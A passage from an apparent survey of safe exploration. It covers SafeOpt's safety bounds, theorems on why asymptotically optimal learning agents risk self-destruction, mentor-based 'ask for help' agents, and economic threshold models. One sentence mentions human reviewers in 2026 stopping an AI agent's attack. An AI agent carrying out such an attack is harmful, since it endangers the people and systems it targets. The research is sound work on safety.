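| SafeOpt, valid formula, norm set too low (2.5) | 0.9% | 13.4% | 3.2% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, valid formula, correct norm (10) | 0% | 0% | 30.4% | 82.5% |
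| SafeOpt, valid formula, norm set too high (20) | 0% | 0% | 68.3% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 90.9% |

Even with the correct norm, SafeOpt was so conservative that it failed to start in nearly a third of runs. Doubling the norm as a safety margin more than doubled that share. LoSBO was just as safe and found better settings, but unlike SafeOpt, it has no proof that the search will eventually cover every reachable setting.

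LoSBO made no unsafe tests in the simulations, but the researchers had calculated L from the function itself and added 10%, so the proof already ruled such tests out. The simulations show that LoSBO's kind of safety reduces performance only slightly, but not that a user could find L for a real machine.

Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers can at least reason about L, because it is a maximum rate of change and engineers often know how sensitive a machine is to its settings. They advise against estimating L from tests on the machine when every failure matters, because those tests would already have to be safe. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) suggest a sensitivity analysis or a simulation instead, but concede that finding an upper limit on L is not trivial. Their survey, *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, shares two authors with the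 2024 critique. A simulation is a proxy test, and if it makes the machine look less sensitive to its settings than it is, the estimate of L will be too low.

### Work in 2025 and 2026

Practice has changed little since the critique. Stenger and colleagues, who surveyed 110 studies on real hardware, report that most applications of safe tuning still set β to a constant such as 2 or 3. They accept that this often produces usefully cautious behaviour, even though it usually voids the guarantee. They also cite a 2019 study in which Wischnewski and colleagues traced unsafe tests to wrong assumptions in the Gaussian process. Many users therefore fix the length scale and similar quantities in advance, but it is often unclear how to choose them for an unknown system.

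How much a broken safety guarantee matters depends on how much damage a failure does. A robot that falls over undamaged has lost one attempt, and for that situation Fiedler and colleagues recommend a different kind of algorithm, which allows a few crashes in exchange for bolder exploration. SafeOpt is meant for cases in which a single failure does serious damage, and a broken guarantee is most harmful in those cases.

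Several researchers have tried to estimate the norm from the test results. *PACSBO* (2024) estimates it separately for different regions, so the search can move faster where the function is smooth. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, give statistical guarantees for such an estimate and prove that the resulting algorithm is safe. They report better safety and performance than earlier methods in simulations and on a real inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor must keep upright. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) continues this line of work.

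These methods spare the user from guessing a bound on the function's norm, but test results alone cannot establish one. A function may look smooth at every tested setting and still dip sharply between two of them, or just outside the safe set, where the algorithm has not tested. Any guarantee for the estimate therefore requires a further assumption about the function.

Other recent work improves the confidence bounds. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) criticises the habit of fixing β and derives bounds that hold for several kinds of measurement noise. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) uses a new type of bound to prove a safety guarantee for each round of tests, again starting from settings the user says are safe. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025)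 extends SafeOpt to groups of machines but still requires users to provide an upper limit on the norm.

Even a better algorithm would need some such assumption. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which is about machines that learn whole courses of action by trial and error, points out that nobody can certify a course of action as safe without assuming something about how the unknown system behaves. Its method requires a safe way to begin, a rough model of the system and a known limit on how wrong that model can be.

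## A learning agent that can make permanent mistakes

SafeOpt tests one machine setting at a time, and a drone that flies badly can land and start the next test from the same spot. A robot that works alone for months cannot start over this way, because each action changes the situation it faces next. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of actions like this. A program called an agent repeatedly observes the current situation, or state, takes an action, and receives a number called a reward. From the results it learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions that should bring as much reward as possible over time.

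The agent does not know in advance what its actions do, so standard methods make it try all of them. Some methods choose a random action every so often. Others treat an untried action as promising until the results are disappointing. With both, the agent loses some reward when it takes a bad action and learns to avoid that action, but this stops working if the action breaks a robot the agent controls.

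Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, reduce the difficulty to a choice they call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. Trying either action risks Hell, but the agent must try one to reach Heaven. No learning method can guarantee a good outcome here unless its designers add an assumption or give the agent help.

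### What ergodicity hides

Researchers usually assume that the environment is ergodic, which in this field means that the agent can get from any state to any other with the right actions. Mistakes can then delay the agent but never permanently prevent it from reaching a state. Many experiments also make mistakes recoverable by resetting the agent after each attempt, like a video game that restarts when the player loses.

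Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, use a delivery robot to show what can go wrong without ergodicity. The robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses one per time step. The safe route takes 20 steps, so a trip earns 80 points. The direct route takes 10 steps but goes through a crowd, where there is a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot. A direct trip earns an average of 0.99 × 90, or about 89 points, so a method that compares average points per trip sends the robot through the crowd.

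A robot that always takes the direct route has a 37% chance of surviving 100 trips. Its expected lifetime total is 90 × (0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 8,910 points. A robot that always takes the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip and keeps earning.

Baumann and colleagues focus mainly on a related meaning of the word, in which rewards are ergodic if the average over many robots at one moment equals the average over one robot's long life. If an owner sends 10,000 robots on their first direct trip, the robots average about 89 points, but each robot's long-run average is zero.

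### Why an agent that must find the best policy tries everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, asked what happens to a learning agent when the environment is not ergodic. They studied agents that meet a standard called asymptotic optimality. Let V^π(h) be the value of policy π after a history h, meaning the reward that the agent can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let V*(h) be the value of the best possible policy from the same point. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if

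V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0

with probability 1 as time passes, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. In the weak version, only the average gap over time has to disappear.

The comparison starts from the agent's current situation. An agent in a trap it can't escape therefore counts as optimal, because nothing could do better from there.

An event is "accessible infinitely often" if the agent keeps returning to some recognisable kind of situation in which a certain policy, followed for k steps, would cause the event with probability at least ε, where k and ε > 0 are fixed. The theorem also makes a "No Heaven" assumption, which is that the agent's value never approaches the maximum of 1, so there could always be something better to find.

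Under this assumption, Cohen and colleagues proved that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, every event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible.

1. Pick any behaviour, such as jumping off a roof, and suppose that the agent tries it only n times although opportunities keep coming.
2. Imagine a second environment that is exactly like the real one until the agent tries the behaviour once more, after which it gets the maximum reward forever.
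3. The agent never makes that extra try. Everything it observes is therefore the same in both environments, and so is everything it does.
4. In the imagined environment, each opportunity that the agent passes up is worth 1, while its own policy is worth less by a margin that does not shrink. The agent is therefore not asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the starting point.
5. So the agent must try every behaviour infinitely often in every kind of situation that keeps recurring.
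6. If the agent's destruction stays accessible, one of these behaviours causes it with probability at least ε each time. The chance of surviving N separate tries is at most (1 − ε)^N, which goes to zero.

Even if ε is one in a million, the agent has only a 37% chance of surviving a million such tries and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving ten million.

The agent can escape destruction only if destruction becomes inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because an advanced agent that can no longer find a way to destroy itself has lost a great deal of ability. They compare such an agent to a patient in a mental hospital who is not allowed a pen. The word does not suit every case, since a chess program that cannot destroy itself has lost nothing.

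One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing out. An asymptotically optimal agent in his place would have had to jump to find out.

### How far the theorem reaches

No robot or AI product has to meet this standard. It covers every computable environment over an unlimited future, and simple exploration methods fall short of it. For example, an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t may never learn about something that appears only at ever longer intervals. The theorem also gives no date by which the harm will occur, so it cannot be used to predict what will happen to a particular machine.

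An agent can also decide that exploring is no longer worthwhile. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, action A always gives a reward of 0.5, while action B gives 0 until some unknown moment and 1 ever after. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the moment never comes. At the start, trying B once is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries B at step 100 and gets nothing, another try is worth at most 0.455. An agent that maximises expected reward then gives up on B for good, even if B would have given 1 from the next step on.

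AIXI is an idealised agent that considers every computable environment and favours simple ones. It is not asymptotically optimal, so the theorem does not apply to it, but that does not make it safe. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) point out in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* that whether AIXI avoids traps or heads into them depends on the beliefs it starts with.

Agents that plan with a learned model can also fail because such models often learn to predict the average next state. If a step leads to a path half the time and into a ravine the other half, the average is a point in between where the agent never lands. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves that a planner given only this average cannot avoid an irreversible outcome.

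The theorem is most useful as a warning to designers, who cannot require an agent to eventually find the best policy in any environment and also expect it to survive in a dangerous one. Cohen and colleagues concluded that research on safe exploration needs a more modest goal.

### Letting a mentor explore

Their own proposal is an agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself. Most of the time it takes the action with the highest expected reward according to its current beliefs. At other times it hands control to a mentor, which can be a person or a trusted program, and learns from what happens.

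Mentee decides when to hand over by estimating how much it would learn. It assigns a probability w to each combination of a possible environment and a possible mentor policy. The information gained from watching the mentor is

Σ w_new × log(w_new / w_old).

An agent that starts with 1,024 equally likely possibilities gains 10 bits when it finds the right one, and then has nothing left to learn. Mentee's initial uncertainty is also finite, so its probability of asking the mentor goes to zero. By then it can accurately predict how much reward the mentor's policy would get, and it would notice if its own policy got less. In the limit it therefore does at least as well as the mentor, and may do better.

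Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid containing reward dispensers and traps. An agent that fell into a trap lost 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor or any of three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 6.7% of steps.

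The mentor in this test could not make a fatal mistake. The guarantee also covers only exploration, so when Mentee acts on its own beliefs, it may misjudge an unfamiliar situation and walk into a trap. Mentee is also an idealised design, because nobody can exactly carry out its calculations over every computable environment.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) makes survival the goal and replaces beliefs about whole environments with a measure of similarity. In each round, the agent sees an input x and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action's payoff μ is the chance of getting through that round without a catastrophe. The agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its chance of getting through all the rounds.

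A payoff of 0.999 in each of 1,000 rounds adds up to 999 out of a possible 1,000, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe in all 1,000 rounds is only 0.999^1000, or about 37%. To have a 99% chance, the agent needs a payoff of about 0.99999 in every round.

The agent never sees these payoffs, since in practice one finds out whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers. Its regret is the gap between the mentor's chance of survival and its own:

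regret = ∏ μ(x, mentor's action) − ∏ μ(x, agent's action).

As the number of rounds T grows, both the regret and the share of rounds with a question should go to zero.

An answer about one situation helps in another only if the agent can transfer what it learned. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption local generalization. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, then

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖.

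The left side is the difference made by taking the mentor's action from situation x′ in situation x. If L is 0.1 and the situations are 0.01 apart, copying the action adds at most 0.001 to the chance of a catastrophe. The condition resembles SafeOpt's limit on change, but here the agent does not need to know L. A larger L still weakens the guarantee.

Local generalization alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues proved that if the share of questions goes to zero, the worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe. In their example, the inputs are random numbers from a range of 0 to 1, which they divide into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly dangerous, with no pattern from one section to the next, so an answer about one section doesn't help the agent in any other.

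Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, and L is 1. The agent never asks a question in at least 9,000 of the sections, so it has to guess there and takes the wrong action in about 450,000 rounds. Each wrong action has on average only a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but the agent's chance of surviving all of them is about e^(−11.25), or one in 77,000.

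The mentor's policy in this example has no pattern for the agent to learn. For their positive result, Plaut and colleagues assume that the policy belongs to a known family that is simple enough for ordinary learning methods. A common measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations in which the family can produce every possible combination of answers. Rules such as "brake if the distance is below some cut-off" have a VC dimension of 1, because no cut-off makes a car brake at the longer of two distances but not at the shorter. A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are not too concentrated in a few places. That condition is unnecessary if the family also has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter measure.

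Their algorithm works as follows.

1. Give every candidate policy a weight. When the mentor answers, reduce the weight of the policies that would have acted differently.
2. In each round, draw a policy at random according to the weights and see which action it proposes.
3. Find the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor's answer was that same action. If it is not similar enough, ask the mentor and follow the answer.
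4. Otherwise take the proposed action. Also ask in a small random share of rounds, to keep the weights accurate.

The weights keep wrong actions rare, and the similarity check limits how dangerous any of them can be. Plaut and colleagues proved that with both in place, the regret and the share of questions approach zero as T grows.

### When an action changes what comes next

In the 2024 model, the agent and the mentor face the same inputs and only survival counts. A surgical robot also has to operate well, and its first cuts affect what it has to deal with later. The 2025 paper covers such cases. Plaut and colleagues start the agent and the mentor in the same state, follow each along its own path and compare their total rewards. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent's total reward falls further behind the mentor's at every step, even though the agent would count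 as a success under asymptotic optimality.

They first show that a learning method that normally gets an answer in every round can manage with occasional answers. Asking for help in unfamiliar states then turns it into a method that avoids catastrophe. Finally, they prove that any method with this guarantee also earns nearly as much as the mentor:

regret in reward ≤ (T + 1) × regret in catastrophe.

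The guarantee against catastrophe holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, including payoffs chosen to track how far the agent's path drifts from the mentor's. Those payoffs allow the result to be extended from survival to reward. Since the regret in catastrophe goes to zero, so does the average loss of reward per step. As far as Plaut and colleagues know, no one had proved this before for an agent with infinitely many possible states, irreversible actions and no resets.

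Progress can be extremely slow, however. If n numbers describe each state, the upper limit on the share of steps on which the agent asks a question shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table leaves out constant factors.

| Numbers that describe a state | Share of steps with a question after a million steps | Steps until the share is down to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 5 | 32% | 10²⁴ |
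| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

These figures come from a worst-case limit, so a real agent might need less help. Plaut and colleagues expect that starting with a set of examples would improve the rates considerably. They do not consider the algorithm ready for practical use, partly because it needs a perfect way to detect unfamiliar states, which is still a major open problem.

### Learning from imagined and real failures

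People can often tell that a situation is dangerous without anyone entering it. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) uses this in a method called ReQueST. The program first learns a model of how the environment responds to actions. It uses the model to generate hypothetical sequences of behaviour, and a person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. A second model learns to predict the labels, and the agent plans with both models.

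Ideally, the program would ask the questions with the highest value of information, but that value is too hard to compute. ReQueST instead looks for behaviour it can't label confidently, behaviour it rates highly and may be overrating, behaviour it rates very low, and behaviour unlike anything the person has seen so far.

In one test, the agent trained in one corner of a map and then started near a trap in the opposite corner. With ReQueST, it recognised every unsafe state and never entered the trap. Agents that had learned only from places they had visited had no information about the trap and failed 75% of the time.

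In these tests, a program that always gave the correct label stood in for the person. Training the model of the environment can also be risky, because Reddy and colleagues trained theirs on random behaviour, which may enter unsafe states. They suggest using safe demonstrations or records of past failures instead. The person judges imagined behaviour, so if the model is wrong about where an action leads, they will be judging the wrong outcome.

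Other methods allow some failures but limit how often they happen. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses constrained reinforcement learning, in which the agent maximises reward while keeping the chance of failure below a set limit. A neural network called a safety critic estimates how likely each action is to end in failure, and it is trained to overestimate. If the estimate is too high, the agent draws another action. In five simulated robot tasks, the method reduced the rate of catastrophic failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods.

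Failures still occurred when the researchers set the limit to zero. The critic learns about failure only from failures, so the agent has to fail a few times before the critic's estimates are useful. Bharadhwaj and colleagues proved that, with suitable limits, total failures grow no faster than the square root of the amount of training, so a hundred times as much training allows ten times as many failures.

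Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, trained simulated robots that can get stuck, for instance by pushing an object off a table. Their system, PAINT, learns to recognise states from which the robot cannot recover and then calls for help. A person resets the scene and identifies the first irreversible state. Every state after it is also irreversible, so the person can find it by repeatedly halving the sequence of steps, which takes about 16 labels for 50,000 steps. On difficult tasks, PAINT needed only about 100 interventions in 3 million steps. However, the damage is irreversible only for the robot, since a person can pick the object up.

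An agent can avoid failures from the start if its designers already know enough. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) extends SafeOpt's certification rule to the states an agent visits, and requires a safe starting set and a correct Lipschitz constant. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) covers agents that learn their goals from human judgements. Under its assumptions, every policy the agent tries keeps a safety margin with probability at least 1 − Tδ, where T is the number of updates. To guarantee a chance of failure of at most 1% over 10,000 updates, δ can be at most one in a million.

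### When the mentor is wrong, slow or absent

A guarantee that the agent will do almost as well as its mentor is worth little if the mentor is unsafe. A mentor with a payoff of 0.999 per round has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds, and an agent with no regret does just as badly. In their 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe. They suggest that if no such mentor exists, it may be better to give up the application.

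A mentor who demonstrates what to do only has to know one safe action, but one who vetoes dangerous actions has to recognise them in time, as human reviewers did in 2026 when they stopped an AI agent's attack. Cohen and colleagues think this difference matters in complex environments. A person may never carry out a dangerous sequence of actions because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and may fail to see the danger for the same reason when an agent begins it.

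Ebtekar and Cohen designed their 2026 agent so that its mentors only have to act safely. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing that a huge loss, −L, is also possible. As it keeps getting good rewards, it grows confident that the loss will not occur in familiar situations. It still believes that something new could cause the loss, and its rewards are already close to the maximum, so it has little to gain from exploring. Suppose L is 1,000 and the agent reliably gets 0.9. It then rejects a new plan that would otherwise give a reward of 1 if it estimates the chance of a permanent loss at more than about 1 in 10,000. If its best plan has an expected value of −1 or less, a mentor takes over.

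Ebtekar and Cohen proved that this agent eventually performs about as well as its best mentor at almost all times. They also proved that the agent's own policy is never the first to cause an event with a sufficiently simple description. This second guarantee stops covering an event once a mentor has caused it, and it never covers dangers that need a long description.

The agent also hands control to mentors at random times so they can explore for it. In the schedule used in the proof, it starts a mentor session at step t with probability t^(−1/3), and the session lasts ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the weight of each step's reward relative to the one before. If γ is 0.99, mentors are in control about 70% of the time around step one million and about 26% of the time around step one billion.

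Mentors must also respond quickly enough. In both models by Plaut and colleagues, the agent gets the answer before it acts, and nothing changes while it waits. An agent that takes 100 actions a second and asks about 1% of them needs about one answer a second, which no person could keep up for long. The agent can wait only where waiting is safe, which it may not be for a car in traffic. Ebtekar and Cohen allow trusted AI policies as mentors. These could answer fast enough, but someone would first have to establish that they are safe.

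An agent without a mentor has to learn about severe harm from milder harm. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues give the example of a person who becomes more careful about food after a bad but nonfatal case of food poisoning. Their model does not yet include this kind of learning.

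## Approaching a threshold that gives no warning

The drug in Rennes caused almost no milder harm that could have served as a warning, and some natural systems may give no warning at all. A fish stock, a lake or an ice sheet can look sound until fishing, pollution or warming passes some level, and then collapse permanently. Economists have asked how far people should push such a system if they know it may have a limit but don't know where. The answer depends mostly on whether people can repair the damage and how soon it shows.

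### What a survived step proves

*Threatening thresholds* (Diekert, 2017) uses the example of a freshwater reservoir near the sea. It refills every year, but if its users draw the water down too far, salt water gets in and spoils it permanently. The users know their present level of use is safe because salt water has never got in at that level. They can find out whether a higher level is safe only by trying it.

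The model assumes that crossing the threshold shows at once and that the collapse is total, however far past the threshold the users went. Let F(x) be the probability that the threshold lies at or below x. If the users know that level s is safe, the chance that they can go a distance d further without a collapse is

(1 − F(s + d)) / (1 − F(s)).

Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and 0.2 is known to be safe. A single step to 0.6 then succeeds with probability 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. If the users stop at 0.4 on the way, the first step succeeds with probability 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 and the second with probability 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.667, so the chance of reaching 0.6 safely is again 0.5. It would still be 0.5 with forty steps of 0.01, because the numerator of each fraction cancels the denominator of the next.

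Taking small steps doesn't make the users safer here, because they learn nothing that could make them stop in time. When they survive a step, they can rule out every threshold below the new level, but the relative odds of the higher ones remain unchanged. Diekert calls this "affirmative" learning and compares it to blowing up a balloon. Someone who has burst many balloons has a rough idea of what size is safe, but still can't tell when a particular balloon will burst.

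Surviving one step can even make the next more dangerous. In the example, a step of 0.2 has a 25% chance of causing a collapse if it starts from 0.2, a 33% chance if it starts from 0.4 and a 50% chance if it starts from 0.6. SafeOpt could widen its safe set step by step because each test measured how much margin was left, but the reservoir's users have no such measurement.

Past safety is also a useful guide only if the threshold stays where it is. If the ground under the reservoir shifts, years of safe use are little evidence that it is still safe. Similarly, a risk that a company accepted for one AI model may be too high for a more capable one.

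### Why the best plan has at most one step

Diekert proved that a single owner of the reservoir should explore once or never. An owner who waits a year learns nothing and faces the same choice again, so a step that is not worth taking now never will be. If further steps are worth taking, the owner should take them all at once, because the total risk is the same and the benefits start sooner.

In Diekert's worked example, using an amount c of water for a year is worth √c, and a collapsed reservoir is worth nothing. Each year counts β times as much as the one before. A step of size d from level s is therefore worth

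√(s + d) + β × (chance that the step is safe) × √(s + d) / (1 − β),

where the first term is this year's water, which the owner gets even if the step causes a collapse. With the threshold again equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the best step is

d = (1 − (1 + 2β)s) / 3β,

or no step if this is negative. For β = 0.8 and s = 0.2 it gives 0.2, so the owner should go to 0.4 and stay there.

| Plan, starting from 0.2 | Chance of collapse | Expected value |
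|---|---|---|
| Stay at 0.2 | 0% | 2.24 |
| Go to 0.4 | 25% | 2.53 |
| Go to 0.4 through 0.3 | 25% | 2.51 |
| Go to 0.6 | 50% | 2.32 |
| Go to 0.6 through 0.4 | 50% | 2.34 |

An owner who has reached 0.4 should stay there, because staying is worth 3.16 and moving on to 0.6 is worth 2.84. Stopping at 0.4 on the way to 0.6 is slightly better than going straight there, but only because it postpones the move to 0.6.

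The best step gets smaller as the safe level rises, because the owner has more to lose and less to gain. Once the safe level reaches about 0.38, the owner should not explore. This is a strong argument for leaving a system alone only when it already works well.

Exploring at most once can still be reckless. The owner takes a one-in-four chance of losing the reservoir forever, and a more patient owner still takes a large risk. With β at 0.99, the owner goes to about 0.34 and accepts a 17% chance of collapse. The owner accepts these risks because the worst outcome in this model is having no water. If a collapse also did separate damage worth more than one and a half times the value of staying at 0.2 forever, then with β at 0.8 the best plan would be not to explore.

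Several users who act separately take more risk, since each keeps the extra water they draw while all of them share the danger. With five users and the same numbers, Diekert's formula puts total use at 0.67, with a 58% chance of collapse. With ten users, they empty the reservoir. Even where a more cautious outcome is possible, it is always also possible that everyone rushes to take what they can because they expect the others to do the same.

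### Overshooting and repair

Small steps limit how far past the threshold the users can go. If the threshold lies somewhere between 0.2 and 0.6, a single step to 0.6 overshoots it by 0.2 on average. Two equal steps overshoot by 0.1 and four by 0.05, provided the users notice the crossing before they step again. Diekert found that gradual exploration can be best if the damage grows steeply enough with the overshoot. Users also explore gradually when they can't move faster.

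According to Diekert, both conditions hold in the climate model from Lemoine and Traeger's *Watch Your Step* (2014). The policymaker in the model watches how the climate responds in each period and learns about the threshold over time. In the simulations, the possibility of a tipping point lowered the optimal peak temperature by up to 0.5°C.

The problem changes more fundamentally when the damage can be repaired. In *Repeated Experimentation to Learn About a Flow-Pollutant Threshold*, Groeneveld, Springborn and Costello (2014) studied a pollutant that does damage above a fixed but unknown level, where the manager can reverse the damage at a cost. The manager can then learn from a crossing, which shows that the threshold lies below the level just tried. If repair were very cheap, a manager who knew only that the threshold was between 0.2 and 1 could locate it to within 0.01 in seven trials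 by repeatedly trying the middle of the remaining range. About half of those trials would cross the threshold. Groeneveld and colleagues found that the best sequence of trials can cross the same threshold several times before the manager stops.

A simple calculation shows why failures can be acceptable. Let p be the chance that a higher level does damage, g the yearly gain if it does not, and K the cost of repair. Leaving aside any gain in the year of a failed trial, a single trial pays if

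(1 − p) × g / (1 − β) > p × K.

The gain lasts forever, while the manager pays for the repair once. If p is 50%, g is 1 and β is 0.95, the trial is worthwhile as long as the repair costs less than 20. If β is 0.8, the limit drops to 5.

People who care more about the future should explore more when they can repair the damage, and Groeneveld and colleagues found that exploration increases as the discount rate falls. In Diekert's model, they should explore less, because a failed step destroys future benefits. Whether harm is reversible therefore determines both how much exploration is worthwhile and whether patience is a reason for or against it.

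### When past steps may already have done the damage

The Greenland ice sheet might take a very long time to show that it had passed a point of no return. Liski and Salanié (2026) model such cases in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*. A planner controls a stock, such as the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, which triggers a catastrophe if it rises above an unknown threshold. The catastrophe follows after a random delay, and until then the planner can't tell whether the stock has crossed the threshold. They compare this to skating on thin ice, except that the planner doesn't notice the first crack. Between that crack and the moment the ice breaks, a skater can still turn back towards the shore, which makes the fall less harmful.

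Liski and Salanié define the "legacy of the past" as the probability that earlier steps have already triggered the catastrophe, given that it has not yet occurred. If M is the highest level so far and P(t) is the probability of getting to time t without a catastrophe, the legacy is

π(t) = 1 − (1 − F(M)) / P(t).

They assume that a triggered catastrophe occurs at a constant rate λ. After a single jump that had a chance c of crossing the threshold, the formula becomes

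π(t) = c × e^(−λt) / (1 − c + c × e^(−λt)).

For the jump from 0.2 to 0.6, c is 50%. If the average delay is ten years, λ is 0.1.

| Years since the jump without a catastrophe | Chance that one is already under way |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 38% |
| 10 | 27% |
| 20 | 12% |
| 30 | 5% |

Two planners at the same level can therefore face very different dangers. A planner who reached 0.6 twenty years ago has good evidence that it is safe, while one who reached it yesterday has none. When harm is slow to appear, taking several steps quickly without incident provides almost no evidence that any of them was safe.

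What the planner should do about the legacy depends on whether cutting back would soften the blow. Let G(Q) be the gain from raising the stock slightly above Q, D(Q) the damage if the catastrophe occurs at that level, D′(Q) the extra damage per unit of stock, h(Q) = F′(Q) / (1 − F(Q)) the risk of hitting the threshold per unit of further increase, and r the discount rate. In the case where the planner keeps raising the stock and then stops, the stopping point satisfies

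G(Q) = λ / (λ + r) × [(1 − π) × h(Q) × D(Q) + π × D′(Q)].

The first term in the square brackets is the danger of triggering a new catastrophe, and the second is the danger of worsening one already on its way. If the planner can do little to reduce the damage, D′ is small and a higher legacy lowers the right-hand side, so the planner stops later. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism, since someone who expects to lose everything soon has reason to enjoy it now.

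If cutting back helps a great deal, the planner should do the opposite. In a carbon-budget version of the model, each unit of emissions brings a benefit b and adds v to the cost of a later catastrophe. Take b = 1, λ = 0.1 and r = 3%, so that λ / (λ + r) is 0.77. If v is 1.2, the expected extra damage is at most 0.77 × 1.2 = 0.92 per unit, which is less than the benefit. A higher legacy then justifies a larger total budget, and above some critical legacy the planner sets no limit and makes the catastrophe certain.

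If v is 3, the extra damage can reach 2.3 per unit. Suppose the stock is already above the highest level a planner would choose if certain that nothing had been triggered. The best plan is then to reduce the stock if the legacy is above 43% and to hold it steady otherwise. The planner would start removing carbon right after the jump, when the legacy is 50%, but would hold the stock steady ten years later, when the legacy is 27%.

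As years pass without a catastrophe, the legacy shrinks, and a planner who had cut back lets the stock rise to its old peak again. If that peak was low enough, the planner goes beyond it. Exploration can therefore stop and later resume, which never happens in Diekert's model. Tankov (2025) found a similar pattern in a model where the planner has only noisy evidence of whether the climate has tipped. The best policy alternated between strict and weak periods as the perceived risk changed.

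Diekert also considered delayed collapse and concluded that exploring at most once was still best. The two results are compatible because the reservoir's users lose everything in a collapse, however little they were drawing, so cutting back could not save anything. Liski and Salanié leave out the possibility that a planner could slow a catastrophe already under way, which would be another reason to cut back.

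Their model may also explain some disagreements about policy. They suggest that Sweden's lenient response to Covid-19 and the stricter responses in Finland and Norway reflected different beliefs about whether the worst was already unavoidable. But they inferred those beliefs from the policies themselves and from statements by Sweden's state epidemiologist, so the comparison illustrates the model but does not test it.

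### Why good news can call for more caution

Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Acting in the Darkness*, studied a danger that is hidden in the same way but that nobody can reduce by cutting back. The stock of past actions only grows. Below the threshold there is no risk, and above it a catastrophe occurs at a constant rate λ and ends all further benefits. An action x brings a benefit of ζx − x²/2 at the time, so someone who ignored the future would always choose x = ζ. The best action is

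x = ζ + ∂V/∂X,

where V is the value of the future and X is the stock. The second term is negative while the threshold may still lie ahead, because acting uses up some of the remaining distance. Guillouet and Martimort call this the irreversibility effect.

In their simplest example the threshold is either at 0, so that the danger has been present from the start, or at a known higher level. If q is the initial probability that it is at 0, the probability after surviving to time t is

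q(t) = q × e^(−λt) / (1 − q + q × e^(−λt)),

the same formula as for the legacy of a single jump. With q = 90% and λ = 1, it falls to 77% at time 1, 31% at time 3 and 6% at time 5.

In this model, survival makes people more careful rather than bolder, because it makes it more likely that they have not yet crossed the threshold. If they have already crossed it, the risk is the same whatever they do, so restraint gains them nothing. The more likely it is that the threshold is still ahead, the more they have to protect.

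With ζ = 2, a discount rate of 1% and the higher threshold at 10, a decision-maker who starts with q = 90% begins with an action of 1.85, while one who knows that the threshold is at 10 begins with 0.59. Both then reduce their actions, and from about time 4.9 the uncertain decision-maker is more careful. Restraint ends abruptly when the stock reaches 10, because the stock must then have crossed the threshold. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range, restraint would weaken gradually towards the top of the range.

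Both decision-makers eventually reach 10, at times 18.3 and 24.7. A user of Diekert's reservoir can stay at a safe level and keep drawing water, whereas here every action brings the threshold closer. In this model, a catastrophe is also no worse than doing nothing from then on, so people have little reason to stop altogether. Guillouet and Martimort note that extra harm from the catastrophe would make the decision-maker more cautious.

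### For and against a precautionary principle

A precautionary principle requires decision-makers to hold back from possibly harmful actions until they have reliable evidence of safety. A perfectly informed and consistent planner would not need such a rule, having already weighed the danger. In *Institutional Design For Environmental Acts*, Guillouet and Martimort (2026) argue for the rule on the grounds that real decisions are made by a series of officials who forget.

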